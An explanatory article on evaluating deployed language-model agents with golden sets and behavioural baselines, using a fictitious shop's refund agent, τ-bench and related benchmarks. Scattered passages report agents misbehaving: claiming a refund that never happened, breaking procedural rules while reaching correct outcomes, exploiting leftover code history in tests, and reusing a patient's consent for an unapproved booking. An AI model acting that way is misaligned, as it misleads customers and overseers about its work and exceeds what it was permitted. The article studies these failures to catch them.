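# Building and maintaining golden sets and behavioural baselines for deployed language model agents

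## What golden sets and behavioural baselines are

A language model agent is a language model together with the prompt, tools and control code that let it act over several steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and do administrative work. The people who run an agent keep changing it by rewriting the prompt, adding a tool or moving to a newer model. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the agent still behaves acceptably, and they need something to compare it with.

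A golden set is a reviewed, versioned collection of cases that defines how an agent should behave. A behavioural baseline is a recorded measurement of how one fixed version of the agent actually behaves, including how much its behaviour varies between attempts. The two are easy to confuse, partly because programmers used "golden" for something close to a baseline well before anyone deployed a language model.

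### A refund agent

A fictitious online shop serves as an example here. Its agent answers order queries and handles refunds, exchanges and complaints. The agent must verify the customer's identity. It may refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, and it must hand any refund request outside those limits to a person. These rules come from the head of customer service, who is the policy owner, the person with authority to say what the agent should do. All figures for the shop, here and later, are illustrative.

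### Cases, trials and graders

A case is one test, consisting of a starting situation, an input and the criteria for acceptable behaviour. One case for the refund agent might start from a database in which a customer's $60 kettle arrived ten days ago, open with a message asking for the money back, and require the agent to verify the customer and refund exactly $60. Since the conversation can run over several turns, a person or a program has to play the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a collection of retail and airline service tasks, uses a second language model for this, with instructions that the agent cannot see.

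A trial is one attempt by the agent at one case, and the pass rate is the share of trials that meet the criteria. Each trial leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. It also leaves an outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the trial ends. The two can disagree. An agent can write "your refund is on its way" while the database holds no refund at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company's engineers, makes the same distinction with a flight: the agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists. (The guide uses "task" for a case, and other writers use "trace" or "trajectory" for a transcript.)

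Outcomes are attractive to score because code can check them. In τ-bench, a trial passes if the final database is identical to the annotated goal state and the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the right dollar amounts. The dialogue can otherwise vary freely. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can break the policy and still produce the correct database, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Similarly, if the refund agent skips its identity check and the customer happens to be genuine, the outcome is correct and only the transcript shows the breach.

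A grader is the code, person or language model that scores a trial. A language model used as a grader is called a judge model. One case can use several graders. Anthropic's sample case for a customer-support refund uses code to confirm that the refund went through, that the agent called the identity check, that the amount was at most $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A judge model rates the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation.

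### What should happen and what does happen

A golden set depends on someone with the authority to decide what counts as correct. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes it as a "living, authoritative reference" for the judgement of an organisation's most skilled experts. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "oracle problem" for the underlying difficulty that the standard of correct behaviour has to come from outside the system. For example, the shop can't find out whether 30 days is the right limit by running its refund agent, however many times it does so.

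A baseline needs no such authority. The team runs one version of the agent repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and records what happens, including things no rule covers, such as how long the agent takes or how often it hands over to staff. Once the cases exist, this takes little extra work. Anthropic lists response time, token usage (the amount of text the model processes), cost per task and error rates among the measures a team can then track.

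A baseline can accurately record the behaviour of a bad agent. Suppose the shop's current version counts the 30-day refund window from the wrong date, so it refunds a kettle delivered 45 days ago in nine trials out of ten. A new version that also refunds it nine times in ten matches the baseline and costs the shop just as much money.

The table compares a new version with both references. Each row describes the new version's usual behaviour over many trials. Both customers have proved who they are and want a $60 refund, which the current version normally gives them.

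| What the new version does | Golden set | Baseline | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the kettle delivered 10 days ago | Matches | Matches | Correct before, correct now |
| Hands over the request about the kettle delivered 45 days ago | Matches | Misses | The change repaired a fault |
| Refunds the kettle delivered 45 days ago | Misses | Matches | The old fault is still there |
| Refuses to refund the kettle delivered 10 days ago | Misses | Misses | The change broke something |

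The last row is a regression, a real worsening of behaviour between two versions of the agent. One failed trial is not enough to show a regression, because it may be chance. A team with only a golden set would see failures in the bottom two rows but could not tell which of them its latest change had caused. A team with only a baseline would see changes in the second and fourth rows, and might well undo the repair in the second along with the regression in the fourth.

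### Where the two ideas come from

Programmers have long re-run old tests after changing a program, which is called regression testing. Normally somebody works out the expected result of each test beforehand, but with old code that is often impossible because nobody remembers what it should do. In *Characterization Testing*, the programmer Michael Feathers instead writes a test with a dummy expected value, lets it fail, and pastes the program's actual output into the test as the new expected value. Feathers admits that this feels like cheating, but the test now detects any change. He argues that a system in production in a way "becomes its own specification", and recalls fixing a bug early on and then hearing complaints from users who had come to depend on it.

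The Code Whisperer's *Surviving Legacy Code with Golden Master and Sampling* describes the golden master, a saved copy of the last output that somebody found acceptable. A different output on a later run does not prove the code wrong, so a programmer has to look at it and then either repair the code or replace the master. Despite its name, the golden master is the ancestor of the behavioural baseline, not the golden set, because somebody only had to accept the existing output. That is a much weaker standard than having a policy owner decide what the output should be.

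Golden sets owe much to held-out data in machine learning, where researchers fit a model to one portion of the data and measure it on another. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes how this practice spread in the late 1980s. The speech dataset TIMIT, first released as a prototype in 1988, already came with the split. For the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that began in 2006, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for a running leaderboard and saved the other half to determine the winner. A team with a deployed agent can similarly keep a sealed set of cases, which it runs rarely and withholds from the people who tune the agent.

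Researchers have mostly been less careful. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statistical theory called for keeping test data locked away, but machine learning practitioners published it on the internet.

### Why exact matching fails

A golden master test compares outputs character by character, or nearly so. The Code Whisperer warns that even ordinary software can have "hyperactive" checks, which fail when a person would have passed the result, and with agents such failures are normal.

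One reason is that a correct answer can be worded in more than one way. Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" are the same answer, but an exact comparison fails one of them. Scoring the overlap in words is not much safer. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, written at Google, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) compare two candidate answers with a reference summary of the Apollo 11 mission. One copies most of the phrasing but has the astronauts land on Mars, and the other is a correct paraphrase. ROUGE, a common measure of shared words and phrases, would score the Mars answer higher. The refund agent could have the same problem, because "I have refunded $60" and "I have refunded $600" differ by a single character.

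Chance is another reason. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose words. Even at zero, output can vary, because small rounding differences in the hardware, some of which depend on how busy the server is, can tip the model towards another word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents vary by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Because agents vary in this way, *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, rejects the single pass-or-fail verdict of ordinary software testing. For the same reason, a baseline has to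 record variation and cannot be one saved transcript.

A popular compromise is to compare structure instead of exact text, checking which tools the agent called and whether the task succeeded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly recommends this, but its sample test still requires the steps and tool calls to equal those of one stored run. Given what Rabanser and colleagues found about the order of actions, such a test would often fail an agent for a harmless reordering. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents, merges two or more successful runs of a task into a branching map in which every complete path is a known good solution. This tolerates more variety, though a good route that no earlier run took may still look wrong.

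Anthropic found checks on a fixed sequence of tool calls too brittle and generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. Its guide mentions a model that failed a flight-booking case as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that benefited the customer. Anthropic considers that a better solution, but an airline might disagree, and a shop that wants its refund limits to hold should be slow to reward loopholes. Some steps also have to happen in a set sequence. The refund agent may read the returns policy before or after it looks up the order, but it has to verify the customer before it pays. A good criterion tests only that constraint and doesn't restrict the agent's other steps.

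### Benchmarks, training sets and silver sets

A public benchmark is a shared set of tasks that lets people compare models. OpenAI separates the "frontier evals" that its researchers use to compare models in general from "contextual evals", such as golden sets, which one organisation builds around its own work. The retail part of τ-bench, with 115 tasks on cancellations, returns and exchanges, is about as close as a public benchmark comes to the refund agent. But its imaginary shop has its own rules, such as one return or exchange per delivered order, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent will respect a $100 limit in this shop. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article reports that in image recognition, model rankings carried over well from one dataset to another but accuracy figures did not. On newer benchmarks that combine many language tasks, even the rankings are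 less stable. A benchmark can therefore help the shop draw up a shortlist of models, but its scores don't show how often an agent will succeed with the shop's own customers.

A model learns from a training set, whereas a golden set measures an agent properly only if the agent has not learned from it. A golden set is contaminated if its cases or their answers influence the agent under test in any way. This can happen most obviously through model training, but also when an engineer pastes a failed case into the prompt as an example.

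A silver set consists of cases that a language model has generated. Rudd and colleagues value silver sets because they are cheap and can avoid the privacy problems of real customer data, and say a team can turn a silver set into a golden one by improving it over time. Review is the most important step, because until the policy owner, or someone acting for them, confirms the expected behaviour, a generated case contains only a model's guess at the shop's policy.

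Rudd and colleagues also name five properties that an evaluation set should have. It should have a defined scope, so the refund agent's cases concern orders and refunds, not general knowledge. It should be demonstrative of production use, with messages like those customers really send, including typos and missing order numbers. It should be diverse, which conflicts with the previous property when most customers ask the same few things. One remedy is to divide requests into strata, groups of similar requests that the team samples and scores separately. The set should be decontaminated, by which they mean separate from the model's training data, a narrower idea than contamination as defined above. And it should be dynamic, because of drift, or change over time, in customers' requests, in the agent, and in the intended behaviour, which changes whenever the shop revises its policy.

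None of the five properties requires the expected answers to be correct. A set could have all five and still contain a wrong expected answer, such as a refund on day 45, so the definition of a golden set includes review.

### Regression suites and capability suites

Cases also differ in what a failure means. Anthropic distinguishes regression suites from capability suites. A regression suite checks that the agent still handles everything it used to, and should pass nearly 100% of the time. A capability suite collects tasks the agent struggles with, and should start at a low pass rate. The case of the kettle delivered ten days ago belongs in the shop's regression suite. The case of the kettle delivered 45 days ago belongs in the capability suite for now, because the current version gets it wrong. A single rambling message in which a customer returns one item, exchanges another and disputes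 a delivery charge probably belongs there too. When the agent passes a capability case reliably, the case can "graduate" to the regression suite.

It is useful to report regression and capability results separately, because a combined pass rate can hide a decline in one of them. Suppose the shop has 80 regression cases with a pass rate of 100% and 20 capability cases with a pass rate of 30%. The combined pass rate is (80 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.30) / 100, or 86%. A new version scores 95% on the regression cases and 50% on the capability cases. The combined pass rate is (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.50) / 100, which is still 86%, although the agent now fails one in twenty of the routine requests it used to get right.

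The pass rate is "nearly 100%" rather than 100% because an agent can fail a case by chance. If the agent passes each of 100 regression cases with a probability of 99%, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all of them in one run is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A rule that blocked every release on a single failure would block this shop's releases almost two times in three, even with nothing newly wrong.

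## Writing intended behaviour down as test cases

Most businesses write their policies for human staff, who fill the gaps with common sense. Code that grades a trial can't do that, so someone has to fill them before turning a policy into test cases. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about the edge cases. Writing the test cases reveals such disagreements.

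### From a policy to rules

The shop first records who owns the policy, here the head of customer service. Questions about the rules go to that person, because an engineer who guesses an answer is making a business decision without the authority to do so.

The refund policy splits into four rules, on identity, the $100 limit, the 30-day window and handover to a person. It doesn't specify whether exactly $100 is inside the limit, whether the day of delivery is day 0 or day 1, or whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole request, in which case two $60 kettles need a person. Under the policy, the agent "may" refund a $60 kettle, so no case can fail it for refusing until the policy owner rules that eligible customers must get their money. The policy also omits some exceptions. For example, the head of customer service remembers that staff never refund personalised goods without asking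 a supervisor.

The table shows the rulings, which are illustrative, with an example from each side of the line.

| Rule | Policy owner's ruling | Agent refunds | Agent hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email address and postcode must both match the account | Both match | Postcode is wrong |
| Amount | The limit covers the whole request and includes $100 exactly | $100.00 | $100.01 |
| Window | Delivery day is day 0, and day 30 still counts | Day 30 | Day 31 |
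| Exception | Personalised goods always go to a person | Plain mug | Engraved mug |

The shop adds these rulings to the policy as version 3.2 and gives that version to the agent, so that the team doesn't grade the agent on rules it never received.

In boundary value analysis, software testers choose test values on either side of a limit. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that tests of language models have no established equivalent, because the inputs are natural language. This is a problem for a rule such as "hand over if the customer is very upset". But amounts and delivery dates are database fields, so boundary value analysis works for them.

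Some limits concern what the agent may talk about. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats advice outside a feature's declared scope as a failure, even when the advice is correct. The shop might apply this rule to questions about consumer law, which customers are likely to ask when refused a refund.

Arbitrary rules especially need test cases. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the prompt of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, its success rate on airline tasks in τ-bench fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the retail rules were close to common sense and an agent could pass most of those tasks without using the policy. A model can't guess an arbitrary rule such as a $100 limit, so cases near the limit show whether the agent follows the shop's own rules.

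### The design of τ-bench

τ-bench is a useful model for the shop because it combines a policy, a database and a simulated user. Its retail section has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach the database only through 15 tools, seven of which change it. The policy document sits in the agent's prompt. The simulated user sees its private instruction and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls.

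The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they return an error if the agent tries a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy text, and the agent has to apply them. The shop should know which of its rules are in each group. If its refund tool rejects anything over $100, the agent can't break that limit, and a $120 case tests only how the agent reacts to the rejection.

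Each task consists of the user's instruction and the database changes that a correct agent would make. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change is to return the bottle, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

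Her preferences are so detailed because they have to leave exactly one correct final database. If an instruction doesn't name a payment method, the simulated user may choose a different one in each trial, and a good agent will fail some of them. Yao and colleagues wrote a draft of each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and removed the ambiguity, then repeated the process. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. (Later audits still found faults in the benchmark.)

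Sometimes a business accepts several results. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a benchmark of 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, allows for this by grouping alternative end states. A trial must reach at least one end state in every group. If customers may choose between a card refund and store credit, the shop could put both in one group.

### A refund case in full

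The following case tests the last eligible day. Its details are illustrative.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | REF-014 |
| Policy clause and version | Refund policy 3.2: identity, amount and window rules |
| Stratum | Refund of a single item |
| Severity | Critical if the agent pays without verifying the customer or pays the wrong amount; medium if it withholds the refund |
| Starting database | The clock reads 10:00 on 30 June 2026. Dana Cole has two orders, both paid by card: a $60 kettle delivered on 31 May and a $35 toaster delivered on 12 June. Neither has a refund. |
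| Simulated user instructions | "You are Dana Cole. Ask for your money back for the kettle. You know your email address and postcode, and give them only when asked. You do not know the order number or the delivery date. Refuse an exchange or store credit. Stop when the agent confirms a refund or passes you to a person." |
| Required outcome | One refund of $60 to the original card for the kettle |
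| Forbidden outcomes | Any other change to orders or payments; a refund before a successful identity check; a false statement about the policy or the refund |
| Graders | Code compares the final database with the required one. Code checks that verification came before the refund. A judge model checks the agent's statements against the policy and the database. |
| Reference solution | Ask for email address and postcode, verify them, find the kettle order, refund $60, confirm the amount to Dana |
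| Author and date | Support team lead, 2 November 2026; approved by the head of customer service, 4 November 2026 |

The clock is fixed because with a real one the kettle would pass its thirtieth day and the correct answer would change. The toaster gives the agent a chance to refund the wrong order. Dana doesn't know the order number, a hidden fact that makes the agent look the order up. The shop also restores the database before every trial, because a refund left over from one trial would turn the next into a request for a second refund. Anthropic saw a related problem in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier trials.

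The ban on "any other change" is deliberately broad because test writers tend to forbid only the failures they have thought of. In a worked example from Anthropic's training material for developers, a coding agent must add logging to an insurer's claims system without exposing personal data. A check for database fields tagged as personal data passes, but a check for any logged response catches a customer's phone number in an untagged free-text field.

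The reference solution is a known way of passing the case. If it passes every grader, the case is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct answer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, automates this check for telephone-support tasks. One set of functions creates the problem, another solves it, and a third tests the final state. The program confirms that the tests pass after the solution and that they don't pass until every step is complete. The second check catches cases that an agent could pass without doing the whole job.

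An author can also rely on knowledge that the agent won't have, such as Dana's order number. To catch this, Vasudevan and colleagues replay each reference route using only the tools and information available to an agent. Running a few wrong solutions also helps to check the graders. For REF-014, the shop could run one solution that refunds the toaster and another that refunds the kettle without verification, and confirm that the graders fail both.

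Finally, two people who know the policy should read the case separately. Anthropic considers a case good if two such experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict.

### Grading the outcome or the path

Outcome grading, which Anthropic prefers, makes agents look better than they are when it is used alone. In Vasudevan and colleagues' tests of 14 models, 921 of 1,974 trials reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a procedural rule on the way. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its trials, but did so while following the rules in only 52.5%. Trials that broke rules were longer on average than those that didn't, so the agents weren't taking shortcuts.

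Other estimates are higher. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes, depending on the model and the type of task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring transcripts from one model on τ²-bench. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Cao and colleagues used a judge model and included failures such as leaving a customer's question unanswered. The violations in *Willful Disobedience* include 11 instances of an agent doing arithmetic without the required calculator tool. The BABA-Bench figure is the most reliable of the three because code checked each action against explicit permissions.

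To decide which steps need a grader, the shop can ask the policy owner whether skipping a step would matter even if everything turned out well. Skipping the identity check would matter because it risks paying a stranger, but adding up without a calculator probably wouldn't.

A required step then becomes a condition on one action. For REF-014, the condition is that for every refund call *r* there is a successful identity check *v* such that

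time(*v*) < time(*r*) and customer(*v*) = owner of the order in *r*.

The second half is easy to forget. In one BABA-Bench trial, a patient allowed the agent to contact a primary care office. The agent then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and cited the same consent. A grader that checked only for earlier consent would have passed the agent. Similarly, passing an identity check does not entitle Dana to a refund on her flatmate's order.

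When some steps depend on others, a test case can specify a partial order, which fixes the sequence only where it matters. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for tool-using agents, does this with "milestones", which are events that must happen. In one task, the agent must look up a contact before sending a message, but it can do the lookup before or after another required step.

What the agent tells the customer also needs a check. Cao and colleagues distinguish whether an agent's actions comply with the policy from whether its statements about the policy are true. The refund agent could correctly hand over a request on day 31 while telling the customer that the window is 14 days. The database would show no error, but the customer might not ask next time. Checks like this usually need a judge model, which also has to be validated.

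### Partial credit and hard constraints

A pass or fail grade does not distinguish partial success from complete failure. Anthropic recommends partial credit for cases with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. However, points for good behaviour can offset unacceptable behaviour.

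Suppose the shop awards 25 points for verifying Dana, 50 for the correct refund and 25 for a clear explanation. One agent verifies her and clearly explains that the refund tool is down, but makes no refund, so it scores 50. Another skips verification but makes the correct refund and explains it clearly. It scores higher, at 75, even though it would also pay an impostor.

The remedy is to multiply the points by a gate *G*, which is 0 if the agent breaks a hard constraint and 1 otherwise:

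score = *G* × (identity points + refund points + explanation points).

The first agent keeps its 50 points and the second gets 0. ToolSandbox similarly sets the score for a whole trial to zero if the agent hits a "minefield", an event that must not happen.

A partial score shouldn't count as a pass. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox trial as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. That threshold may be adequate for comparing research methods, but a refund agent that completes only slightly more than half of its task has not served the customer. The shop can use partial scores to find where the agent goes wrong, and count a trial as passed only if it meets every required criterion.

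Averages over many cases can hide the same kind of failure. If ten of the shop's 100 cases test identity checks, and the agent fails three of those but passes everything else, it passes 97% of all cases but only 70% of the identity cases. Chishti and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each category of risk. In their example, an assistant that writes code needs a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting every time and no security violations. They acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their trial by intuition, and a shop would have to choose its own too.

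### Paired cases

If the shop tested only requests that the agent should hand over, an agent that handed over everything would get full marks. Anthropic had to avoid the same problem when it built evaluations for web search in Claude, because it wanted the model to search when necessary but not for everything. The team wrote some queries that called for a search, such as one about the weather, and others that the model should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation.

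The shop can write pairs of cases that differ in only one detail. REF-015 is the same as REF-014 except that the kettle arrived one day earlier, on 30 May. This puts the request on day 31, so the agent must hand it over. An agent that passes one case and fails the other is probably miscounting days or ignoring the window. The other rows of the rulings table give similar pairs.

It helps to score each pair as well as each case. In a set of 20 pairs, each with one request to refund and one to hand over, an agent that always hands over passes 20 of the 40 cases. That 50% score makes the agent look as if it partly understands the policy, but it passes none of the pairs because it gets every refund request wrong.

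Cases in which the agent shouldn't act also need to specify something it should do. If REF-015 required only that no refund appear in the database, an agent that crashed on the first message would pass. The required outcome should therefore include a handover ticket that gives the expired window as the reason. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of τ-bench, whose single success score does not distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal.

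### Simulated users

A simulated user makes it possible to run the same conversation hundreds of times, but it introduces its own errors, so its instructions have to be thorough. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes the private brief in τ-bench-style tasks as a persona, the facts the user knows, the facts the user doesn't know, a goal and any special instructions. The unknown facts are easy to omit, and if the brief doesn't list them, the model may invent an order number.

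Even with a good brief, the model playing the user makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the user, and the readers found errors by the simulated user in 40% of retail conversations. In 12% of retail conversations, the error made the task impossible to complete. At that rate, a perfect agent could pass only about 88% of trials.

Changing the model that plays the user can also change the result. Jain and Sandhu kept the agent fixed and tried seven simulated users on 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A team that upgrades its simulated user and its agent together will struggle to tell which one changed the pass rate.

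The simulated user's most common mistake was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, so nobody would notice it from the scores, but in successful trials it reduced the agent's tool calls by about one on average. If the simulated Dana opens with her email address and postcode, REF-014 no longer tests whether the agent asks for them.

Real customers are harder for an agent to serve than simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People were less polite and terser. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer.

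The shop can't just subtract 14 points. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users overstated success on moderately difficult retail tasks and understated it on the hardest. The understatement is partly a product of the design, because the hardest tasks were those on which the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, so its success rate with real people could not be lower. More worryingly, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group.

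Asking the model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to a person got worse. Giving the model less to make up looks more promising. In the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated user operates a mock phone and reports what it shows. Barres and colleagues found errors in only 16% of those conversations. Dana could likewise have a small tool that returns her postcode or a photograph of the kettle when the agent asks.

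Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The shop's support staff could play Dana for an afternoon before each major release, ideally without making her too polite.

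## Choosing which cases to include, and how many

REF-014 tests how the agent handles one customer with one kettle. To learn how the agent handles the shop's work as a whole, the team needs many cases, and where the team looks for them will affect the results.

### Sources of cases

The bug tracker and the support queue are good places to look for the first cases, and Anthropic recommends both to teams whose agents are already in production. A past failure makes a useful case because the team knows the agent can get it wrong. But a set that contains only past failures can't show how often the agent fails.

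Support tickets have another bias, because customers decide whether to write one. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Tickets also tend to miss mistakes in the customer's favour, since someone wrongly refunded $60 on day 45 probably won't complain.

A random sample of production transcripts shows what customers ask for and how often, and it includes failures that nobody reported. But it can easily miss rare requests. If somebody tries to get a refund on another person's order in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of 200 conversations contains no such attempt is about 82% (0.999^200).

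Experts can write the missing cases, such as the $100.01 refund and the engraved mug, but they may also write too many about problems they find interesting. Any convenient source of cases can differ greatly from real use. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared real requests to coding agents with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from reported software issues. Bug fixing made up 67% of the benchmark tasks but only 14% of the real requests that had a task label.

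Synthetic cases are easy to produce, and Rudd and colleagues suggest varying them by asking the model to adopt different personas. But synthetic cases are biased towards a model's idea of what customers want. One way to reduce this bias is to take the type of request from real conversations and let the model invent only the details. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) does this by turning workflows from production transcripts into new conversations with follow-up questions, refusals and tool failures.

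A model can also generate more pairs like REF-014 and REF-015. Commey gives the example of one customer returning a damaged item and another returning an item after changing their mind.

Commey also recommends recording whether each case came from production, a failure or a generator. The shop adds this to the case as another field, which it will need when it calculates pass rates.

### From a transcript to a replayable case

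Suppose a transcript shows a customer getting a refund for a lamp. Before the shop can use the transcript as a test case, it has to remove the personal data, restore the database to its state before the conversation, write instructions for a simulated user and decide what should have happened.

Some transcripts won't become cases. Shi and colleagues started with about 20,000 sessions, picked 300 candidates and kept 129. They rejected fragments, near duplicates, and requests that depended on private files or remote systems they couldn't reproduce. They also rejected trivial requests, because they wanted tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. The shop should keep its trivial requests, since customers make so many of them. It should also count its rejections by type. If every dispute that involves the courier's live tracking system is rejected, the set will under-represent delivery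 problems.

The simplest way to remove personal data is to mask it. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) replaces phone and ID numbers in telecom conversations with a placeholder. Masking is fine for conversations that people or models only read, but an agent can't verify a customer whose email address and postcode are both masked. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses fictional records and preserves the links between them, so that an order still belongs to a customer with a payment and a support history.

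The shop can do the same by giving the lamp's buyer the same invented name, email address and postcode in the messages, the account and the order. It keeps the price and the number of days since delivery, because these determine the right answer. Somebody also has to read the free text, because customers mention neighbours, illnesses and workplaces there.

Rebuilding the database is harder because a transcript contains only what the tools returned. The buyer's other orders may not appear in it, and the live database has changed since. The best solution is to save the customer's records when each sampled conversation starts. For older transcripts, the shop can follow Shi and colleagues, who restored what the transcript showed, undid any changes made during the session, inferred the rest and marked it as inferred. In the lamp case, the shop has to delete the agent's refund, or the next agent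 will find that the customer already has the money.

The invented details in a case have to be consistent with each other. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates customer-service cases, requires every reference to lead to an existing record and every status to permit the expected action. For example, if a case says a lamp arrived ten days ago, the lamp can't still be marked "in transit".

Shi and colleagues checked the rebuilt environment by replaying the recorded tool calls in it. A model scored how well each result matched the original, from 0 to 1, and the mean was 0.92. But a high score shows only that the environment supports the calls the original agent made. A new agent might look up an order that the old one never opened and find nothing. The shop should therefore fill in all of the customer's orders. It should also run the reference solution from a fresh copy of the database,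 as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) does for its tasks.

The shop uses the customer's messages to write instructions for a simulated user rather than replaying them, because a new agent may ask different questions. The required outcome comes from the policy, not from what the old agent did.

Exact replay works when the team has changed only the code around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the input and output of each model call and tool call, after removing secrets. In one example, an agent used an order's identifier as the refund amount. The test replays the model's recorded refund request against the repaired refund tool to check whether the tool blocks the payment. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) similarly combine recorded traces with fixed model behaviour in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. Such tests are cheap to run and repeatable,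 but they can't show whether a new prompt would prevent the mistake, because the model's decision comes from a recording.

### Stratified sampling and weights

Suppose the shop sorts a month of conversations into four strata and draws 50 at random from each. These figures are illustrative.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Cases | Pass rate | Share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 50% | 50 | 96% | 48.0% |
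| Refunds | 30% | 50 | 90% | 27.0% |
| Exchanges | 15% | 50 | 84% | 12.6% |
| Complaints | 5% | 50 | 70% | 3.5% |

The plain average of the four pass rates is 85%, but it treats complaints as a quarter of the shop's work. To estimate the pass rate on real traffic, the shop multiplies each stratum's pass rate *p* by its share of traffic *W* and adds the results:

weighted pass rate = Σ *W* × *p* = 48.0 + 27.0 + 12.6 + 3.5 = 91.1%.

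Commey suggests representing each type of request in proportion to its traffic, which would make the weights unnecessary. With 200 cases, however, that would leave only 10 complaints. The 95% margin of error for the weighted pass rate is roughly 1.96 × √(Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases in each stratum. With 50 cases in each, the margin is 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a proportional sample. For complaints alone, it is about 13 points with 50 cases and 28 with 10. Using equal numbers therefore gives the shop a much more precise pass rate for complaints, with very little loss of precision overall.

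The shop needs to know how well the agent handles complaints because mistakes there are expensive. Out of every 100 conversations, the agent fails about 2 order queries and 1.5 complaints. If each failed order query costs the shop $1 and each failed complaint costs $40, those failures cost $2 and $60 respectively. Yet if the pass rate for complaints fell from 70% to 50%, the weighted pass rate would only fall from 91.1% to 90.1%. The shop should report complaints separately so that nobody overlooks such a fall.

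Attempts to get a refund on someone else's order are even rarer, and the shop may have to write nearly all of those cases itself. It should leave them out of the weighted figure and report the number of failures, because a single failure may be enough to stop a release.

Weights correct only the mix between strata, not a biased sample within one. If 20 of the 50 complaints came from the bug tracker, the 70% pass rate would probably be too low, and changing the weight on complaints wouldn't fix it. The shop therefore records where each case came from, so that only randomly sampled cases count towards the estimate for real traffic. Each stratum's share also needs to come from recent traffic, since a sale or a delivery strike can change it within days.

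Four strata are easy to sample, but a team may want to match real traffic on several labels at once, such as the type of request, the language and the type of customer. Sampling every combination would take far too many cases. Shi and colleagues had 171 categories on six axes, so they set a target for each category and repeatedly chose the request that filled the largest gaps. A request scores

(target − number chosen so far) / target

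for each of its labels, or zero once the category is full, and the request with the highest total goes into the set. If the target is 90 refunds and the set has 45, a refund request scores 0.5 on that label.

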